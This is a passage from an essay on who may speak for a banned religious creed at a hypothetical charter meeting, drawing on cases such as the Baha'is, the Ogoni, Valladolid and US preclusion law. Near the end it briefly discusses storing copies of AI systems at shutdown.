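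When a government can close every organisation in the country, only people abroad can speak openly. After Iran's 1979 revolution, the authorities executed many elected leaders of the Baha'i faith. They banned its institutions in 1983, and the national assembly dissolved itself. The Baha'i International Community, which represents the faith at the United Nations, continued to report what was happening, and in 1985 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on human rights in Iran that mentioned the Baha'is. In 1993 a UN investigator published a confidential 1991 Iranian memorandum that recommended blocking the community's development, which no Baha'i in Iran could have safely publicised.

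The Baha'i International Community has a better claim to represent Iranian believers than most bodies abroad, because both recognise the same elected world council. But the council sits in Haifa, Israel, and Iranian officials have long accused Baha'is of spying for Israel. In 2010 an Iranian court gave seven informal leaders of the community long prison sentences on charges that included espionage. A spokesperson abroad can therefore give the authorities a pretext to prosecute believers at home, and she should ask those believers, where she can, what she may safely say.

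Groups without a worldwide organisation can join an umbrella body. The Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization, founded in The Hague in 1991, admits peoples who have no adequate voice at the UN. The Ogoni of Nigeria's oil-producing delta joined in 1993 through a movement in which the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa was prominent. That June, officials stopped him from travelling to a UN human rights conference in Vienna. In February 1995, while Saro-Wiwa was on trial, a mission from the organisation collected testimony in Ogoniland about killings by soldiers. Nigeria hanged him and eight others that November.

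The mission brought out testimony from people who could not travel, which is more reliable than an exile's memory of home, but it could not protect those who testified. The umbrella body also requires its members to accept principles that include tolerance and non-violence. The ascetics might have to persuade it that painful rites are compatible with these principles before it would speak for them.

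### Las Casas at Valladolid

In April 1550 Charles V, king of Spain, halted Spanish conquests in the Americas because he doubted that they were just, according to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*. That August a panel of more than a dozen theologians and officials met in Valladolid to hear two opposing speakers. The scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda spoke first, for three hours (Lyons, 2023, *Human rights, Christianity and conquest*). He drew on Aristotle to argue that Indigenous Americans were natural slaves and that Spain had a duty to conquer and then convert them. Sepúlveda had never visited America, according to PBS's *All the World is Human*.

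His opponent, the Dominican friar Bartolomé de Las Casas, had lived there for decades. He had been bishop of Chiapas in southern Mexico, and as a young man had profited from Indigenous forced labour. He spoke for several days. Simon Fraser University's lecture slides, *Council of the Indies at Valladolid (1550-51)*, stress that nobody invited Indigenous people to take part.

Las Casas could report facts that Sepúlveda did not know, about well-governed societies and massacres by Spaniards. He also addressed human sacrifice, the hardest part of the case. He argued that everyone agrees people owe God the best they have, and that nothing is more precious than human life. People without Christian revelation could therefore reasonably conclude that they should offer God human lives. He thought they were mistaken, but that they would have been foolish to abandon their ancestors' religion because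 armed strangers told them to. He added that a war to stop the sacrifices would kill far more innocent people than the sacrifices did.

Las Casas thought this practice terribly wrong, yet he defended it by showing how it followed from the worshippers' own devotion. He did not excuse it as a custom that did little harm, as an outsider might defend the ascetics.

But Las Casas, as a Christian bishop, could describe their religion only as an understandable error. He could not tell the panel that the old gods were real, or that the world would suffer if people stopped worshipping them. Lyons notes that both speakers agreed that the aim was to spread Christianity, but disagreed about whether war was a just way to do it. Las Casas insisted that nobody may force people to convert, but he hoped that gentle preaching would persuade them all. The rights he defended rested on Christian ideas, such as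 humanity's likeness to God, according to EHNE, an online history encyclopaedia.

A Franciscan manuscript from 1564 reconstructs a conversation from 1524 in which Aztec priests defend their religion to newly arrived friars. The priests say that their gods have always provided rain and food, and that nobody should lightly destroy their ancestors' way of life. Their reply survives only because a friar, Bernardino de Sahagún, wrote it down.

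Alcoff warns that anyone who speaks for others also shapes how people see them. Las Casas did this in his published account of the conquest, where he compared Indigenous people to gentle sheep. The comparison made cruelty to them look worse but left little room for people who fought back or rejected his faith.

The panel met again in 1551 and never issued a joint verdict. In 1556 a group of Indigenous nobles in central Mexico wrote to the new king, Philip II, describing their mistreatment and asking him to make Las Casas, who had been their advocate, their protector. The letter is good evidence that he had spoken well for them about abuse, but not that he had represented the old religion, because the nobles wrote as Christian subjects and nobody who still worshipped the old gods could safely have signed.

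### Wrongs that the tribunal cannot recognise

If the panel had sent for the Aztec priests and guaranteed their safety, it would still have asked them whether war was a just way to make them Christians. The priests might have wanted to ask what right the Spanish had to convert anyone, but the panel had no rule under which they could win that argument.

In *The Differend* (1983), the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard defined a differend as a conflict that nobody can resolve fairly "for lack of a rule of judgment applicable to both arguments". Unlike in an ordinary lawsuit, where both sides accept the rules for proving harm, the tribunal uses one side's rules, and the other side's complaint does not count as a complaint under them.

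Lyotard gives the example of Martinique, a former French colony in the Caribbean that is now part of France. A Martinican can sue if officials violate her rights as a French citizen. But if she thinks it is wrong that she is a French citizen at all, no French court can hear that complaint, because her right to sue depends on the citizenship she objects to.

An ascetic at the charter meeting could complain that the police had beaten her, since everyone there regards a beating as harmful. But if she complained that the ban had deprived her of pain, the delegates would record a benefit. A pseudonym or a good lawyer would not help, because the delegates would hear her complaint in full and still find no injury.

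Courts have rules that partly avoid the conflicts Lyotard describes, so the difficulty is less hopeless than his idea can make it look. Freedom of religion lets a judge protect a practice without deciding whether the beliefs behind it are true. An ascetic could therefore ask a court that sees no value in hardship to protect her right to choose it. She could keep her community this way, though the legal claim would leave out part of her view, since her creed may teach that pain is a duty and not a choice like any other.

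The delegates could also ask the ascetics which question they think the meeting should decide, and record the answer in the ascetics' own words. The delegates would still have to decide by some rule, probably their own, but later readers could see from the record what that rule had left out.

### Rival spokespersons

Once a banned group has a way to be heard, several people may claim to speak for it. On 15 February 2023, Trasta Komercbanka's liquidator and a lawyer whose authority he had cancelled each filed an appeal for it at the EU's Court of Justice. The liquidator asked for at least €162 million in damages. The court dismissed his appeal in *Trasta Komercbanka AS împotriva Băncii Centrale Europene* (2024) because he had signed it himself instead of using an independent lawyer. It dealt with the lawyer's appeal in *Judgment of the Court (Ninth Chamber)* (2025).

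In *Hasan and Chaush v. Bulgaria* (2000), two groups of Bulgarian Muslims each claimed to lead the community. The government registered one leadership, which removed the chief mufti, Fikri Hasan. The European Court of Human Rights held that this violated religious freedom, because a state should not favour one leader of a divided community or force it to unite under a single leader. This extends the rule from the bank cases to a government that chose between genuine believers rather than imposing an outsider.

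Exiles and people who stayed may disagree because they face different risks. Exiles can speak more freely than people at home, where the authorities may be listening, but they do not live with any hardship a policy causes there. Many Cuban exiles in the United States have supported strict American sanctions. In 2010, 74 dissidents living in Cuba signed a letter in favour of letting more Americans visit the island, though other dissidents there opposed the idea.

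The people who stayed may also split over how far to cooperate with the authorities. Around 1960 the officially recognised leaders of the Soviet Baptists accepted state restrictions that discouraged children from attending services. Many members refused and formed an unregistered movement, and the police imprisoned hundreds of them. A foreign visitor would have met the official leaders, who could travel and receive guests, and might have concluded that Baptists were content. Still, those leaders had kept some churches open, and many believers were probably grateful.

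Such a split became dangerous among the Ogoni. In 1993 the movement's president and vice-president resigned after a dispute over Saro-Wiwa's decision to boycott a national election, and Saro-Wiwa took over. In May 1994 a mob murdered four Ogoni leaders, including the former vice-president, Edward Kobani. The government blamed Saro-Wiwa and hanged him after an unfair trial. An outside body that recognised only his movement would have heard little from Ogoni who thought his methods reckless, but it could hardly have relied on the government instead, which was using the murders to destroy him.

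The delegates should therefore seek the views of several ascetics instead of looking for one person to speak for them all. They could hear the exile, and ask a trusted lawyer to collect statements from believers at home, including any who would accept a quiet amnesty instead of a territory. They should ask each spokesperson where other ascetics disagree with her, and be suspicious if she says none do.

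They should hear the defector too, since people who left may know about abuses that leaders hide. But she should appear as a witness to what happened to her under the creed, because her support for the ban cannot count as the believers' consent.

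## What a representative may do, and whether the result binds the absent

Once the delegates have let someone speak for the ascetics, they must decide what else she may do and what happens to the ascetics if she loses. The more fully she represents them, the harder it may be for them to challenge the result later.

### A scale of powers

Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, surveys dozens of proposed institutions, whose powers range from giving advice to vetoing laws. Lawyers add two powers that outlast the original decision, trusts and the reopening of old cases. The table lists these powers in rough order of strength.

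| Power | What the ascetics' representative could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| To be heard | Answer the case for the ban | The delegates can ignore her |
| To demand reasons | Make the delegates reply to her in writing | They can give bad reasons |
| To delay | Postpone the ban while she gathers evidence | They can wait and then vote as before |
| To veto | Block the ban | One person can hold up everyone's charter |
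| To hold a share in trust | Keep resources for believers who come forward later | The share is of little use while the practice is a crime |
| To reopen the case | Ask for a new decision when believers can appear | Nobody can fully rely on the first decision |

The Science and Environmental Health Network (an American environmental group) and a Harvard human rights clinic have described how a duty to give reasons might work. An ombudsman would report on a policy's effects on future people, the responsible officials would have to answer in writing, and the ombudsman could then respond. A court could later read the exchange. But Rose warns that weak advisory bodies can become a substitute for taking future people's interests into account.

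Rupert Read has proposed a much stronger body for the United Kingdom, a third chamber of parliament made up of ordinary people chosen by lot. It could veto bills and propose its own. Rose worries that new veto powers may cause gridlock and leave later generations with more inherited arrangements that they cannot easily change. If the ascetics' representative had a veto, she could also wreck a charter that was preventing a war, and every other excluded group could reasonably ask for the same power.

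### Delaying a law or proposing one

The philosopher who proposed court-appointed guardians for posterity has also designed a power of delay. Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, calls it a sub-majority rule, because a minority of a fixed size can use it whatever the other members want. It would work as follows:

1. At least one-third of the legislators object that a bill could seriously harm posterity. They must present a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would be enough if nobody answered it.
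2. The burden of proof then shifts to the legislators who reject the objection.
3. Legislators who oppose the delay, perhaps 10% of the total, can take the dispute to a constitutional court. The court can refuse the delay if it finds the evidence unconvincing or suspects a political trick.
4. Otherwise the bill waits until after the next election. The minority can instead demand a referendum, which should take place between one and two years later.

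The majority of legislators or voters still makes the final decision. Ekeli expects the rule to influence bills before anyone uses it, because delays are burdensome and a majority that wants to avoid one has a reason to listen.

A delay keeps the existing law in force, and that law may be worse for posterity than the bill. Suppose a government proposes a carbon tax, and a third of the legislators argue that slower growth will leave future people poorer. If the court accepts their evidence, emissions continue for several more years on the ground that this protects posterity. Ekeli answers that minorities who abuse the rule risk losing in court or at the next election, and that even abuse may start a useful debate. This is a fair reply about cynical legislators, but it does not help when the objectors are sincere and the danger comes from doing nothing.

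Jörg Tremmel, who also defends public offices for future people, would let those offices propose laws. Rose reports his plan to merge four German advisory bodies on sustainability and the environment into a fourth branch of government, which could introduce bills instead of only vetoing them. Such a branch could challenge a bad status quo directly, but a majority could vote down every bill it proposed.

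The ascetics would get little from either plan in its original form. Almost every delegate supports the ban, so the ascetics' sympathisers will never make up one-third of the meeting. Ekeli concedes that his rule loses much of its value when a short-sighted supermajority is more or less permanent. Delay would also leave in place the existing bans in the believers' own countries.

The delegates could adapt both ideas by letting the ascetics' guardian herself impose one delay and put one amendment to a vote. A delay of a year or two would give a trusted lawyer time to collect statements from believers in hiding. An amendment creating a small ascetic territory, for example, would give delegates who dislike both the creed and a total ban something to vote for.

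### Who has to accept a judgment

Someone who has lost a case normally cannot bring the same claim again or reargue an issue that the court had to settle to reach its judgment. Lawyers call this *res judicata*, "a matter already judged". People who took no part in the case are generally still free to sue over the same dispute.

An exception covers people who had a representative. The US Supreme Court noted in *Richards v. Jefferson County* (1996, available on FindLaw) that a judgment binding a guardian or trustee may also bind the ward or the trust's beneficiaries. This is why the bank in *Mullane* wanted a court to approve its accounts.

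The best-known limit on the exception comes from a dispute over a racial covenant in Chicago. About five hundred landowners were said to have agreed not to sell or rent their land to Black people. The agreement would take effect only if the owners of 95% of the street frontage signed it. When Carl Hansberry, who was Black, bought a house there, some of the landowners sued to enforce the covenant against him.

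Hansberry's side replied that the covenant had never taken effect. The trial judge found that the owners of only about 54% of the frontage had signed, but still ruled against the Hansberrys. In an earlier case, *Burke v. Kleiman*, a white landowner had sued to enforce the same covenant, and both sides had told the court that the owners of 95% had signed. Illinois's highest court held that this landowner had represented everyone whose land the covenant covered, so the Hansberrys could not dispute whether enough owners had signed.

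The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940). Justice Stone accepted that some members of a group can represent the rest if they all want to assert the same right or resist the same duty. But this covenant gave each owner both a right to enforce it and a duty to obey it, so two owners could want opposite things. People who had sued to enforce the covenant could not represent people who wanted to defeat it. Stone also warned that letting them do so would invite the "fraudulent and collusive sacrifice of the rights of absent parties".

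The Hansberrys won the right to argue that the covenant had never taken effect. The Court did not declare such covenants unlawful, and according to Illinois Courts, the justices did not make them unenforceable until eight years later, in *Shelley v. Kraemer*.

The ascetics could use Stone's reasoning if the delegates treated "the religions" as a single group. Leaders of other faiths might attend the meeting, accept the charter and agree to the ban. These leaders would have the same kind of interest in religious freedom as the ascetics, but would have used it to support the exclusion.

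### A friend is not a representative

In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), the Supreme Court restated when a person is bound by a lawsuit that someone else lost. Greg Herrick wanted technical documents to help restore his vintage F-45 aeroplane. The Federal Aviation Administration refused to release them because they contained trade secrets. Herrick sued and lost, and the appeals court remarked that he had failed to challenge two assumptions behind the ruling.

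Less than a month later his friend Brent Taylor, another enthusiast, asked for the same documents. Taylor then sued with Herrick's lawyer and raised the two missing arguments. The lower courts dismissed his case because they considered Herrick his "virtual representative", a phrase British politicians once used to defend a narrow electorate.

The Supreme Court rejected that doctrine. Justice Ginsburg's opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Non-Party Preclusion*, lists six established reasons for binding someone who was not a party. They include agreeing to accept the result, controlling the earlier case, and having had an adequate representative, such as a guardian or trustee. For representation to count as adequate, there are at least two requirements:

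- The representative's interests must align with those of the absent person.
- Either the representative must have understood that she was acting for others, or the court must have taken care to protect them.

Sometimes the absent person must also have had notice of the case. Taylor had no notice, and Herrick had sued only for himself. The Court therefore sent the case back, leaving open only whether Taylor was secretly acting as Herrick's agent.

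If Herrick had been Taylor's properly appointed guardian, his failure to raise the two arguments could have ended the matter for both men. The same could happen to the ascetics' descendants. Suppose a believer in 2300 asks a court to lift the ban. She can say that she has never had a hearing if nobody represented her at the charter meeting, but if the delegates appointed a guardian who made a feeble case, the ban's defenders can reply that she has already had one.

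A delegate who wants the exclusion to last therefore has a reason to support a weak guardian, much as a bankrupt asbestos company has a reason to want an agreeable opponent.

*Taylor* gives the believer some protection, but judges who thought her interest was a life without pain could find that a guardian who supported the exclusion was aligned with her. The delegates should prevent this by stating in the appointment that a guardian for holders of the creed must argue against the exclusion.

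Refusing to take part is a poor alternative. An exile who thinks the meeting unfair might stay away to preserve later believers' right to sue, but that right is useless if the charter creates no court to hear them. Even if there is a court, a believer may still lose because of an earlier case that does not bind her, since, as Ginsburg observed, precedent lets judges dispose quickly of repeated suits.

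### When a settlement can be reopened

A representative who cannot settle anything will also find it hard to bargain. In 1984, companies that made Agent Orange, a herbicide American forces sprayed in Vietnam, agreed to pay 180 million dollars because the settlement was supposed to end every claim by exposed veterans. The delegates might likewise offer the ascetics a territory in return for a promise never to ask for more, but they would have less reason to do so if any later believer could ignore the promise.

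The Agent Orange settlement also shows how a final settlement can harm people who fall ill later. It paid claims for ten years. Daniel Stephenson and Joe Isaacson fell ill after the money for individual claims had run out, and were diagnosed in 1998 and 1996, respectively. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Agent Orange back in court*, the remaining money had gone to research and services for veterans, including an estimated 239,000 who had been exposed but had no symptoms by 1994.

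The judge who had overseen the settlement dismissed both men's lawsuits. An appeals court let them continue (opinion on Justia) because nobody in 1984 had adequately represented veterans whose illnesses would appear after the payments stopped. The Supreme Court divided equally in 2003, which left that ruling in place for Stephenson. His reopened case was heard, but he lost for a different reason and received no money, because the manufacturers had supplied the herbicide under government contracts.

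Scholars disagree about how easy it should be to challenge a class settlement in a later lawsuit. Bassett (2009), in *Just Go Away*, reports that several commentators want to make it harder. She concludes that binding absent class members is inconsistent with the unifying principle behind the rules on finality.

Under the American Law Institute's summary of the law, an issue that a court has decided generally stays settled, but a judge may reconsider it when there is a clear and convincing need (*§ 28 Exceptions to the General Rule of Issue Preclusion*). The reasons include harm to people who were not parties, and special circumstances that left the losing party without an adequate opportunity or incentive to argue the point fully.

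The charter could use a similar rule. Believers could reopen the exclusion if their guardian had a conflict of interest, missed a serious argument or had no safe way to consult them, but not merely because they disliked the outcome. This would give the delegates a reasonably stable agreement and a reason to choose a good guardian, since a bad one would leave the exclusion open to challenge.

### Giving the ban an expiry date

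Laws also bind people who have never been involved in a court case. Thomas Jefferson thought that one generation had no right to bind the next. He wanted every law, including the constitution, to lapse after 19 years, a figure he based on mortality tables. James Madison and others objected that this would cause instability and discourage long-term investment. Rose adds that people need lasting institutions to govern themselves, so a constitution that keeps expiring would undermine the freedom Jefferson wanted to protect.

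The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that there is no problem, because living majorities can change any law they inherit, so the only laws that apply to future people are those they themselves affirm. Rose replies that people born just after a law passes will be outvoted for decades by the generation that made it. The ascetics may always be a minority. And if AI systems enforce the charter permanently, even a majority could not change it.

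The delegates could set an expiry date for the ban alone. It would end after, say, 25 years unless delegates voted to renew it, and believers or their guardian could speak before each vote. This avoids most of Madison's objection, because the constitution, the territories and the courts would stay in place. A hostile majority could renew the ban every time, but it would have to give its reasons again, perhaps to people who had learned more about the creed.

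### Reserved shares and saved copies

Reserving resources for the absent can protect them without anyone winning an argument on their behalf. Bostrom and Shulman suggest giving past generations more than 1% of humanity's allocation, so the size of that share depends on what humanity gets. If humans control 10% of the accessible resources, as Bostrom and Shulman also suggest, 1% of that is one-thousandth of the total. If humans get only 0.01%, as in the compromise with super-beneficiaries, the dead get one-millionth. Either share could be a vast amount of resources.

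The delegates could hold a similar share for the creed. A trustee could keep it for the founder's followers, including any born later, and return it to the common stock if nobody claimed it within an agreed period. The share would be of little use to a believer who still faced prison, so the delegates would also need a way to lift the ban inside the territory.

Saved copies offer something like this for AI systems. Bostrom and Shulman recommend permanently storing the final state of the most advanced systems at shutdown. If that is too expensive, they recommend keeping enough to recreate it exactly, such as the trained model, the training data and what users typed. They think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of a system's running cost on storage, or $100,000 for a system that cost $100 million to run.

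Developers may have to restrict an AI system because it could be dangerous, and the system may deserve compensation for that. If they keep a copy, they can deal with the danger now and leave the compensation for later, when people with better ways to control dangerous AI can revive the system and compensate it. The delegates could therefore stop running the AI ascetics without making the decision final. They cannot do the same for human believers, who will not get back the years they spend in prison.

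A stored copy gets nothing unless somebody later chooses to revive it, and that person would also have to decide what counts as compensation. An AI ascetic that really holds the creed might not value a comfortable life.

Every reserve also needs protection from people who want to spend it. Bostrom and Shulman think two rivals could trust an AI system to enforce their agreement if they built it together, or if the less skilled side designed it and the more skilled side checked it. Both methods assume that each side has engineers. The ascetics' trustee would need money to hire independent experts, because otherwise the delegates could build in a loophole that nobody on her side would notice.

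### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers can show when a reserve is justified. Suppose the whole future is worth 1,000 points, and the delegates are choosing between a permanent exclusion and a reserve of 0.1% of resources that a later body could release to the ascetics.

If the exclusion is right, making it permanent loses nothing, while the reserve loses 1 point because its resources lie idle. If the exclusion is wrong, the creed contains an important insight about pain that everyone else has missed. Assume that excluding it forever then loses 50 points. The reserve saves 40 of them because living communities could show other people what they were missing. The other 10 are lost because this happens late.

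Let *p* be the chance that the exclusion is a mistake. The expected loss is 50*p* with a permanent exclusion and (1 − *p*) × 1 + 10*p*, or 1 + 9*p*, with a reserve. The reserve is better when *p* is above 1/41, about 2.4%.

This assumes that the later body never releases the reserve by mistake. A delegate might fear that it will, and think that an ascetic territory does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary territory of the same size does good. She would then lose 100 points from a territory with 0.1% of resources. If the chance of a wrongful release is 5%, she loses 6 points under the reserve when the exclusion is right, and the reserve's expected loss becomes 6 + 4*p*. The reserve is then better only when *p* is above about 13%.

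| Chance that the exclusion is a mistake | Expected loss: permanent exclusion | Expected loss: reserve, reliable later review | Expected loss: reserve, 5% chance of wrongful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.09 | 6.04 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 1.45 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 5 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 10 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

If a reliable review will follow, the ascetics' representative has to persuade the delegates only that there is more than about a one in forty chance that they are wrong. She does not have to persuade anyone that pain is good. She could point out that the delegates have heard almost nothing from believers. She should also try to make a wrongful release less harmful, for example by accepting inspections and a guaranteed right to leave, because the threshold depends heavily on how harmful it would be.

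A delegate who is certain that the creed is worthless will set *p* at zero, and no calculation will change her mind. The figure of 50 points is also disputable, because the delegates have to estimate what they would lose if their own standard of value were wrong.

They might also object that the same argument would justify a reserve for every imaginable value system, and a thousand reserves of 0.1% would use up the whole future. The delegates could avoid this by creating one common reserve of, say, 1% for all exclusions that later prove mistaken. They would still have to preserve the creed's books, or there might be nobody left who knows what the reserve was for. Bostrom and Shulman likewise advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially any that "could mistakenly eliminate the will to reverse them".
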